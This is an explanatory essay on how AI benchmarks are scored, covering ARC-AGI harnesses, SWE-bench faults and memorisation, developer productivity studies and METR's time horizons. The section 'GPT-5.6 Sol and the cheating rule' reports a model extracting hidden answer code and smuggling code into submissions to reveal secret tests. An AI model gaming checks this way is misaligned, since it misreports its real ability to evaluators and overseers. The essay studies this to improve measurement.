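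The foundation's evidence is suggestive but limited. ARC stores each colour as a number, and during a test Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote that 3 was green and 6 was magenta. Both are correct, though the prompt contained only numbers and never mentioned ARC. The model's training data clearly included ARC material. But people have published a great deal about these puzzles, and the model could have learned the colours from that writing without much practice at solving them.

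A year later, AI systems had beaten the second version too. According to a German-language press release from the winning side, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, the AI researcher Yi-Chia Chen's entry scored 91.25% in the 2026 contest, using open-source AI without an internet connection. The 2025 winner had scored 24%. Four teams in 2026 passed 85%, the threshold for a grand prize that nobody had won before.

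### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, uses games. A player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured squares and can press a few keys or click on a square. There are no instructions, so the player has to discover both how the game works and what counts as winning. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The designers left out numbers, letters and pictures of familiar objects such as keys. They also checked that the games weren't too alike. Two games probably were if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate programs combined.

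*Schema* (2026), which tests a system on the benchmark, counts 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for tests run by the organisers, and 55 private ones for the contest. The score depends on how many levels a system completes and how many actions it takes compared with first-time human players. The penalty for extra actions is quadratic, so taking twice as many actions as the human baseline earns about a quarter of the credit for a level, and taking ten times as many earns about 1%.

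The human baseline comes from about 500 members of the public. For each level, it is the median number of actions taken by the players who completed it. People can solve every game, though not everyone necessarily will. A typical player who got stuck somewhere, or who took more actions than the median on several levels, would probably score less than 100%.

In March 2026 the best frontier model scored 0.50%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 also scored below 1%. These scores probably reflect a failure to understand the games rather than the quadratic penalty for using extra actions. ARC Prize had expected wasted actions to remain a weakness of AI, but it later found that frontier models tend either to miss how a game works or to understand it and then play about as efficiently as people.

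Some of that failure, however, came from the harness. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, July 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did much better when the harness kept its earlier reasoning and condensed long conversations so that they could continue. In one game, no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol completed all six levels with these settings.

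ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists three systems from other developers that scored between 99% and 100% on the public games that same month. One of them, baseline1, writes a working model of each game in Python and uses it to plan. It cost $400 in total, or $16 a game if it played all 25. But anyone can study the public games before designing a system for them. ARC Prize noted that one successful entrant in the ARC-AGI-3 contest had found that results on the public games didn't reliably predict results on the contest's leaderboard.

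### Two scores on the same day

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, and ARC Prize published two scores for it on the semi-private games, 62.7% and 99.9%. Both are correct. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that they come from two harnesses, and gives the results for every level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model works through before it acts:

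| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
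| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

A long game takes many separate requests to the model. The Standard harness works the same way for every company's models. It supplies all the information needed to solve a game, but only what the model writes in its notes carries over from one request to the next. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the conversation when it gets long.

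The Standard score is for comparing models from different companies under the same conditions. The adapter score shows how well Astra could perform for a customer when run with OpenAI's own software. ARC Prize now plans to publish both kinds of result, though it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness.

Neither score is obviously the right one for comparing Astra with people. The human players remembered their own reasoning, so the adapter is closer to their conditions in that respect. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it run its own code. For a maze game, Astra wrote separate programs for finding a path, fighting guards and predicting patrols. The people had no such tools, and ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its software.

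TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra with no reasoning in the adapter beat Astra with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness by 34 points. It also corrects a comparison that many outlets, including TNW, had published between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, still eight times as high. If OpenAI's two settings tripled Sol's score on these games too, Sol would get about 23% in conditions like those in which Astra got almost 100%. TNW's headline is therefore half right, since the harness accounts for the last 37 points of Astra's score, but Astra's lead over the earlier model does not depend on it.

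Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports a harsher criticism, that Astra's records rely on heavy optimisation of prompts. ARC Prize's account of the adapter doesn't support this for ARC-AGI-3, because it describes a better memory and nothing that would tell the model how a particular game works. It is fairer to criticise the publicity. In OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, ARC Prize's president Greg Kamradt says that Astra used fewer actions than people on 96% of levels and had effectively reached human parity on the benchmark. He doesn't mention that the 96% figure was achieved with the adapter.

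In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reports that by the end of the year GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched in November, had scored 100% with a provider adapter. The contest winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56% on the private games with a system that can run offline.

### Practice, ability or computing power

Astra's results suggest that its higher scores did not come from more inference compute. In the Standard harness, maximum reasoning cost about half as much as no reasoning and scored 27 points higher, presumably because a model that reasons before it moves needs fewer moves, and each move costs money. In the adapter, too, the runs with no reasoning cost the most and scored the lowest. For o3, by contrast, much more compute did raise the score by about 12 points. A forecast based only on budget would have been roughly right about the direction of change for o3 but wrong for Astra.

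Training compute hardly predicted ARC-AGI scores. The GPT models gained five points in four years, and then o3 gained over 70. On ARC-AGI-3, the best scores rose from under 1% to 62.7% in about half a year, far faster than training budgets could have grown. Changing the kind of training seems to have mattered more than increasing the amount, although the companies publish too little to confirm this.

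Practice explains more of the scores on the first two versions. Developers trained on public and artificial puzzles, and scores fell almost to zero with each new version. o3 scored 87.5% on the first version but an estimated 4% on the second, which had the same format and which untrained people could still solve. One might have expected a broad ability to work out rules to carry over better. The comparison is imperfect, because the new puzzles took people ten times as long and the 4% estimate was for a much cheaper setting. Still, a drop that large suggests that a good part of the first score came from skill specific to the first kind of puzzle.

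The main evidence that models also gained the ability comes from ARC-AGI-3. Astra had to discover the rules of games that OpenAI should not have seen. In the adapter at maximum effort, it used an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline. It also invented a compact shorthand for recording how objects interact. The time each version lasted is also evidence. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years, ARC-AGI-2 less than two and ARC-AGI-3 under six months. If models had gained nothing general from earlier versions, each new version should have lasted about as long as the one before. But companies were also trying harder, and by 2025 four of the largest were reporting ARC scores when they released models.

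A system can finish a game in fewer actions without being a more efficient learner in Chollet's sense. His definition accounts for everything a system knew and had practised beforehand, but the ARC-AGI-3 score counts only actions inside the game. A person who had spent years on thousands of similar games would also need fewer moves than a member of the public seeing one for the first time. In its report on Astra, ARC Prize doesn't discuss whether OpenAI trained the model on games of this kind. Researchers could run an equal-practice test, like the one Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues ran on exam questions, by giving Astra and an older model the same thousands of artificial games to practise on and measuring how much of the gap between them remained.

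Even a solver that really learned each rule may have learned it only in a narrow form. *PotARCin* (2026) examines whether models that do well on ARC-AGI-1 can also use a rule in closely related tasks, beyond filling in the answer grid. For example, a person who understood the bouncing line could also point out the mistake in someone else's drawing of it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the wider concern that ARC defines general intelligence so tightly around one class of puzzle that it measures aptitude for that class. The contest winners lend this some support, since a system built for these puzzles can score over 90% on ARC-AGI-2 and still not be expected to do other work, such as running an office. The same score may therefore be good evidence of broader ability in a general model but almost no evidence of it in a specialised one.

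Knowing the cost as well as the score helps with some of these problems. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots cost against score because the organisers regard efficiency as part of intelligence. The plot can separate a system that works out an answer from one that tries a thousand, and it shows whether paying a person would be cheaper. For ARC-AGI-3, people received about $13 for each game they attempted and $5 more for each one they completed. If Astra's best run with each harness covered all 55 semi-private games, it cost about $475 a game with the Standard harness and $340 with the adapter. But cost per task leaves out training, so a system would look efficient on the plot even if a company had bought its skill by spending heavily on artificial puzzles beforehand, which is what Chollet set out to expose.

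ARC Prize regards Astra as meaningful progress towards generalisation and a noticeable step up from earlier models, but not as AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the world mostly lacks. In 2024 Chollet suggested a different sign of AGI, which is that people would no longer be able to invent tasks that are easy for ordinary humans but hard for AI. ARC Prize is now considering how to test whether AI can improve itself and innovate in open-ended ways. Neither is easy for ordinary humans, so the kind of task Chollet described may be getting hard to find.

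## SWE-bench and the work of software developers

A score on ARC puzzles is not enough to establish that a model can do useful work, because people don't solve such puzzles for a living. SWE-bench is closer to a real job, since its problems are bugs and missing features that users of real software reported and programmers then dealt with. Researchers have also measured how using AI affects programmers' output, so software is one of the few fields where benchmark scores can be compared with results from actual work.

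### From a repaired fault to a test item

Programmers keep a project's code in a repository, and many repositories are public on the website GitHub. A user who finds a bug describes it in an issue. Someone writes a patch, which is a set of changes to the code, and submits it as a pull request. The project's maintainers review the pull request and merge it into the code or ask for changes.

For *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue, and that included tests, which are short programs that run part of the software and check the result. They then ran the tests with and without the programmer's repair, and kept only the pull requests where at least one test failed without the repair and passed with it. This left 2,294 problems.

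One of them comes from SymPy, a library for doing algebra. SymPy has a function that solves equations such as

x⁵ ≡ 289 (mod 17)

which means finding every x whose fifth power leaves the same remainder as 289 when divided by 17. Since 289 is 17 × 17, that remainder is zero, so x = 0 is a solution. A user reported that the function left it out.

The model gets the text of this report and all of SymPy's code as it stood before the repair. It has to find the right function and change it without seeing the tests. A program then applies the model's patch and runs the tests that failed before the original repair, along with tests that already passed, to check that the patch hasn't broken something else. The model gets credit only if every test passes. Across the benchmark, the average project has 438,000 lines of code, and the average repair adds or removes 33 lines.

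### From 2% to 81%

In 2023 the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the problems in SWE-bench. By early 2025 the leading systems solved 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up version, and by February 2026 the best score was 80.9%.

Better models account for only part of this rise. In the 2023 experiment, a simple search program chose which files to show the model, and in about two thirds of the problems it found none of the files that needed changing. Claude 2 solved 4.8% of the problems when Jimenez and colleagues gave it the right files, and 5.9%, three times its original score, when they also cut those files down to the lines around the repair. In later systems, called agents, the harness lets the model search the code for the right files itself, run programs and try again.

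The problems changed as well. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the original problems in 2024 and kept 500 that seemed fair. Epoch AI describes the revised benchmark as mainly a test of fixing simple bugs in a few well-known projects. Since the models, harness and problems all changed together, these scores can't isolate the effect of training compute. Still, even 5.9% is far below 80.9%, and much of that gap must come from models that are better at repairing code or better prepared for these repairs.

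### Unfair tests and remembered answers

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem. They found serious faults in the tests or description for 59.4% of the problems.

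The SymPy problem is one of these. The programmer who added the missing solution fixed three issues in the same pull request, and the tests cover all three, but the model is given the description of only one. Models often make the repair they were asked for and then fail the tests for the other two. The engineers found tests for unmentioned requirements in 18.8% of the problems they examined. In another 35.5%, the tests accept only one way of writing the repair. For example, the tests for a problem from the Pylint project load a function called get_annotation, a name that isn't in the description, so a model that solves the problem with a function of any other name fails.

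OpenAI found faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems it audited, which is 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If no honest solution could pass them, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%. The best score of 80.9% was therefore about 3 points below the maximum, although it seemed to be 19 points below. Faults are probably much less common among the other 362 problems, because OpenAI audited the ones that a strong model kept failing.

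OpenAI also found signs that the answers were in models' training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. While working on one of them, from the website toolkit Django, the model wrote that a parameter called edit_only might have been added around version 4.1. The tests require that parameter, but the problem description does not explicitly state the requirement. A programmer working on the problem at the time could not have known what a later version would contain.

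To look for more such cases, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about the benchmark for up to 15 rounds per problem. GPT-5.2 reproduced the fix for one issue when given a fragment of the issue. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a problem's description and fix from its ID number. OpenAI does not report how many problems each model had memorised, so we can't determine from these examples how much memorisation raised the models' scores.

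Unfair tests lower a score and remembered answers raise it, and the two errors can hide each other. Suppose a share f of the problems have unfair tests. A model passes a share s of the fair problems and, thanks to memory or a lucky guess, a share m of the unfair ones. Its score is

(1 − f) × s + f × m

With 82 unfair problems out of 500, f is 0.164. Imagine a model that solves 90% of the fair problems and remembers enough to pass 31 of the unfair ones. It scores 81.4%. Another model that remembers nothing would get the same score by solving 97.4% of the fair problems. The second is clearly the better programmer, but the benchmark puts them level. (Memory can also help on the fair problems, which would make the first model's 90% too generous.)

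OpenAI concluded that higher scores no longer reflected meaningful improvement in real software work. That is reasonable for the last few points below the ceiling, but much less plausible for the whole rise from 2%. Older models were also trained on plenty of public code, and Jimenez and colleagues found that most of them did about as well on problems from 2023 as on earlier ones.

### The replacement had the same trouble

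OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. On its 731 public problems, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of the problems are broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher counted 200 broken problems (27.4%), and teams of five engineers counted 249 (34.1%).

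If the 30% of problems judged broken were impossible, no model could score above 70%. The leading model scored higher, so it must have passed many of them. Some of these problems have tests so lax that an incomplete repair passes. This was the engineers' most common diagnosis for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents' for 4.1%. Even if only the other broken problems are counted as impossible, the highest possible score is about 75% on the engineers' count and 77% on the agents'. Models must therefore sometimes have guessed or remembered what an unfair test required. OpenAI's earlier probing had found less contamination in Pro than in Verified, and no model had recited a complete repair.

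A faulty test can make a score too low or too high. On SWE-bench Verified, the main concern was correct fixes failing the tests. On SWE-bench Pro, some incorrect fixes also passed.

### Would the maintainers merge it?

A patch that passed the tests still needed a maintainer's approval to get into one of these projects. METR (2026), a research organisation known for measuring how long a task AI systems can complete, paid four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects to review 296 patches by five models, covering 95 problems. All but 31 had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

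Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before, and they accepted 68%. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% becomes 50%. The models' test scores were still on average 24 percentage points higher than their adjusted acceptance rates, with a standard error of 2.7, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half the patches that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

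Some of the rejected patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or did not fix the bug, even though they passed every test.

The study's main weakness is that each model had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, whereas human programmers usually revise a patch in response to comments before it is accepted. METR thinks better instructions might fix many of the style problems, and does not claim that the models lack the ability to write acceptable patches. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025. The gap also seemed to widen by about 10 points a year, but the evidence is weak because the trend was no longer statistically significant when METR counted only the models that led the field at release.

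METR also looked for good patches that had failed the tests. Maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches for 27 problems and found valid ones for only one problem. This does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's audit, which examined whether the tests could fail a correct repair, not whether these particular repairs were correct. A model can get a problem wrong even when its tests are unfair. The sample is also small, and none of the examples in OpenAI's account of the audit comes from the three projects that METR used.

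### Timing developers with and without AI

A patch that needs rewriting may still save time, or it may take more time than it saves. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial for METR that tested this. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and a random draw decided for each task whether they could use AI.

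With AI, tasks took 19% longer, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and after the trial they still believed it had made them 20% faster. This is a reason for caution about surveys that ask programmers how much AI helps them. The leading systems at the time solved about half of the problems in SWE-bench Verified.

Random assignment gives this study the cleanest design in this section, but it covers only sixteen people using the tools of early 2025. METR began a larger trial that August, with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and over 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero, ranging from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

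METR considers these results unreliable because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part if they had to do half their work without it. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial. One avoided submitting issues that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers more selective. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, which made it hard to measure the time they spent on each task. The missing tasks are mostly ones where AI would have helped a lot, so the true gain was probably larger than the measured one.

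An outside analysis supports this explanation. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If developers were less likely to submit such tasks to the trial, the overall estimate would be too low. But the analysis cannot measure the speed-up on tasks that nobody submitted, and 12% is still modest.

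### Twice as many pull requests

Trials of single tasks also don't measure what happens when a whole company reorganises around AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 active developers were submitting an average of 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 average of 21.2.

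The factor of 2.09 includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company. To isolate the effect of AI, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after adopting the tools with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same over those months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use reached in April 2026. The estimate depends a good deal on the method. Averaged over all the months since adoption, their basic method gives a gain of 42%, while two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, give 14% and 18%. Neither stricter estimate is statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that the stricter methods attribute to the passage of time gains that really came from growing use of AI. They may be right, but nearly everyone at the company was using more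 AI in early 2026, so their data are not enough to tell.

When a target is public, people may inflate the number, for instance by splitting one pull request into two. The researchers found little sign of this. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and developers worked only about one more day a month. But the researchers had no measure of what the extra code accomplished, and longer code is not necessarily more useful.

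Reviewing became the hard part because the company's pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share where a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers did not undo merged changes more often than before, which is mildly reassuring, though this measure would miss code that works now but is hard to maintain later.

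The main weakness is that developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. The company's conditions were also unusually favourable, with no limits on spending for AI tools, and He and colleagues regard their results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average. Even there, the gain was 44% in repositories created since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, which could not be distinguished from zero. SWE-bench draws its problems from long-established projects, so models' high scores come from the kind of code where this company's developers gained least.

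### From lines of code to released software

A pull request is only an intermediate product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured the gains at later stages of development, using public GitHub records and Microsoft's data on who used which AI tools for a sample of more than 100,000 developers. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from exactly one year earlier, because developers in a same-year comparison group might have been using AI undetected.

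The researchers measured output at several stages, including commits, which are bundles of changes that a programmer saves with a short description, and releases, which are packaged versions of the software for people to use. The estimates below combine three generations of tools: programs that complete a line as the programmer types, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

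| Output per developer | Multiple of the level before AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits therefore rose by 180% and releases by 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. If AI multiplies the previous stage's output by A and human effort stays the same, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

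[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ measures how strongly a stage responds to a small increase in what it receives, and σ measures how easily extra code can replace human effort. The researchers estimate σ at 0.25, so ρ is −3. If θ is 0.5, for example, doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by 21%. An unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26%, because somebody still has to review the code and decide what to release. The model does not account for the possibility that programmers could get around this limit by spending less time writing code and more time reviewing it.

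Demirer and colleagues also examined four app marketplaces. The number of new apps had risen to varying degrees, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the marketplaces. The extra apps may be poor, or users may take more than three months to find them.

The main weakness is again that nobody assigned the tools at random. A developer might take up an AI tool just as a busy period begins. Demirer and colleagues tested for this with two products that are not AI tools, and commits rose by 14% after developers subscribed to one and 23% after they adopted the other. Some of the 180% rise probably also comes from when developers took up the tools. The 180% is also an average of each person's percentage change, so someone who goes from one commit a week to three counts as much as someone who goes from 50 to 150. For agents that work alongside the programmer,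 the gain was 217% among the least active quarter of developers and 62% among the most active. The figure for releases covers only the minority of developers who had released something in the weeks before they took up the tool.

The most relevant evidence on whether scores predict anything outside the test comes from people who started using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, within three weeks of its launch. Their output jumped again after a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, arrived in November 2025. Early users of the older line-completion tool, whose model did not change in the period studied, had no such second rise. This suggests that better models do get more work done. However, a similar analysis by He and colleagues could not confirm this, because a made-up model release in August 2025 appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones.

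### What the gap is made of

Part of the gap between an 81% test score and these much smaller gains comes from the test itself. If GPT-5.2 recalled all 31 of its suspicious solutions from memory, they added about six points to its score on SWE-bench Verified. Patches that passed every test without fixing the fault also raised scores without reflecting a better ability to repair software. Unfair tests hide some real ability, so any one model's score could be too high or too low overall.

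Other losses come from work that the test leaves out. SWE-bench doesn't score code for readability or for following a project's habits, and somebody else has already decided which fault to repair. The 81% score is therefore not the share of a developer's job that the model can do. Models may well neglect work that the tests don't check because developers train them to pass tests, much as Sutskever suspects. Even so, a model that writes ugly but correct patches can repair faults, just as a programmer who writes them can.

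A brilliant human programmer who suddenly wrote three times as much code would leave reviewers with the same backlog, so slow review is not the model's fault. The drop from 180% more commits to 30% more releases is therefore poor evidence that models have merely learned to pass tests, but it is good evidence against forecasting economic output from coding scores.

The available studies cannot show exactly how much each cause contributes to the gap, because they cover different people, tools and kinds of output. Experiments could separate the causes. Testing on new, private problems would lower a score that depends on memory. Letting agents revise their patches after a maintainer's comments would show how much of METR's 24-point gap comes from allowing only one attempt. The company that He and colleagues studied has already tried to speed up review by handing much of it to machines, and its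 output kept rising. It may take years of maintaining that code to find out whether the human reviewers were catching problems that the machines missed.

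## METR's time horizon: how scoring rules change the result

METR expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, which is a length of human working time. You can't tell from a score of 81% on SWE-bench how big a job a model can handle, because the percentage depends on which repairs are in the benchmark.

### From pass rates to hours

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. Each model then attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a failure. METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

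P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives one half.

The log-odds of success, the logarithm of P / (1 − P), fall by the same amount every time the task length doubles. Take an invented model with a 50% horizon of 4 hours, whose log-odds fall by 0.6 per doubling:

| Length of task | Chance of success |
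|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 86% |
| 1 hour | 77% |
| 2 hours | 65% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 35% |
| 16 hours | 23% |

At 80% success the odds are 4 to 1, and the logarithm of 4 is 1.39. The model reaches that level on tasks 1.39 / 0.6 = 2.31 doublings shorter than 4 hours:

240 minutes / 2^2.31 ≈ 48 minutes

So the same model has a horizon of 4 hours or 48 minutes, depending on how reliable it has to be.

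A 4-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes people, not how long the model works alone. When models can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks, so a model's chance of success on a particular 4-hour task may be much higher or lower. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A developer can't get a long horizon by stringing short tasks together, because METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

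### How fast the horizon has grown

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's time horizon estimates as 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). These estimates lie near a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so the horizon doubles at roughly regular intervals. The interval is shorter when the line starts later. METR (2026) estimated in January that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024.

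But some doublings of the time horizon may be harder than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the data for 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for the models. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

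This makes the recent growth more impressive. From GPT-4 to o1, the horizon doubled about every 6.3 months, mostly across the easy range that Fithian found. From o1 to Claude Opus 4.6, it doubled about every 3.4 months, across a harder range. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours, but even a 5-hour horizon would mean a doubling every 4.8 months.

### Few long tasks, and rough times for them

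METR's estimates become less reliable as models improve. The expanded task set it introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, 31 of which take people 8 hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the set as already nearly saturated. METR now warns on its tracker that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable.

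METR (2026) analysed its own modelling and found that about 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four. The lengths of some of the longest-rated tasks are probably overestimates, which would inflate the horizons of the strongest models. A rough correction lowers Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 25% to 40%, but METR has little confidence in the exact amount.

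Because of the curve's shape, passing more easy tasks can lower a model's 50% horizon. Strong models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and the logistic curve can fit those failures only by becoming shallower, which stretches it towards longer tasks. When METR altered the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled.

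On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake that had also made the curves too shallow. Its fitting procedure penalized steep slopes, and removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. A 20% drop is about a third of a doubling, or roughly a month of progress if horizons double every 89 days, so the correction matters for a single model's estimate but barely affects the long-term trend.

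A few tasks can make more difference than that. Excluding the tasks whose descriptions and solutions are public lowers Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a handful of machine-learning problems where it did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them. A LessWrong post, *how to game the metr plot*, points out that in 2025, when the leading models' horizons were between 1 and 4 hours, METR had only 14 tasks in that range. Their topics were public, so a company could have practised on similar work, perhaps without meaning to. This is a good reason to distrust small differences between models, but a much weaker reason to doubt the growth from minutes to hours, which took several generations of models from rival companies.

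### GPT-5.6 Sol and the cheating rule

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had run in the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. On another, it submitted trial solutions with hidden code that revealed the secret tests.

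| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not stated |

One scoring decision alone makes the highest figure at least 24 times the lowest. If horizons double every four months, that gap equals about a year and a half of progress.

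For example, suppose a model makes ten attempts at 16-hour tasks, solving three honestly, failing three and cheating on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the four cheating attempts are excluded, and 70% if they count as successes. If the log-odds of success fall by 0.6 with each doubling of task length, as before, these rates imply horizons of about 6, 16 and 43 hours.

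Counting a cheating run as a failure makes sense if the aim is to measure whether the model can do the task as instructed, which is what most customers want. Using the same rule to estimate what the model *could* do means assuming that it would have failed without cheating. This may underestimate the model's ability, because it may have cheated on a task it could have solved, just because cheating was quicker.

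Leaving out the runs where the model cheated assumes that it would have done about as well on them as it did on its honest attempts at tasks of the same length. But models probably cheat most where the honest solution is hardest to find. If so, the remaining runs are too easy and the estimated horizon is too long. For Sol, this rule also left no data on several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the interval is so wide.

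If runs in which the model cheated count as successes, getting past the checker is treated as the ability being measured. Breaking a test environment takes skill, and someone worried about AI hacking has reason to measure it. But hours of human work are the wrong unit for that skill, because METR timed people doing the tasks properly. A person allowed to steal the answer to a 20-hour task might need only one hour.

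None of these rules can show how Sol would have done if it had been unable to cheat. To find out, METR would have to close the loopholes and run the tasks again. METR suspects that prompts and task wording affect how often models cheat, so another laboratory could get a different rate from the same model. METR searches for cheating with language models and keywords, and has people review the flagged runs, but any cheating that goes unnoticed counts as success under every rule.

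METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based partly on benchmark scores OpenAI supplied and partly on the long-term trend. That is sensible, but Sol's result then can't also be independent evidence for the trend. A similar choice arose with GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, where two harnesses gave different but defensible scores.

### When people judge the work

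An agent may pass without cheating and still produce work that isn't usable. In 2025 METR compared automatic scoring with people's judgement of the whole result and found that agents did substantially worse when people judged them. The maintainers in METR's SWE-bench study would have rejected about half the patches that passed automatic scoring.

Stricter scoring can shorten the horizon by a larger fraction than the share of passing work it rejects. If reviewers reject a quarter of the passing work at every task length, the invented model from earlier needs an automatic pass rate of 67% for half its work to be acceptable. It reaches that rate on tasks of about 1 hour 48 minutes, so its horizon falls by more than half. If reviewers reject half the passing work, the acceptance rate cannot exceed 50% at any task length, and the model has no 50% horizon. However, if reviewers rejected a quarter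 of every model's passing work at every length, all the horizons would be shorter but would double just as fast.

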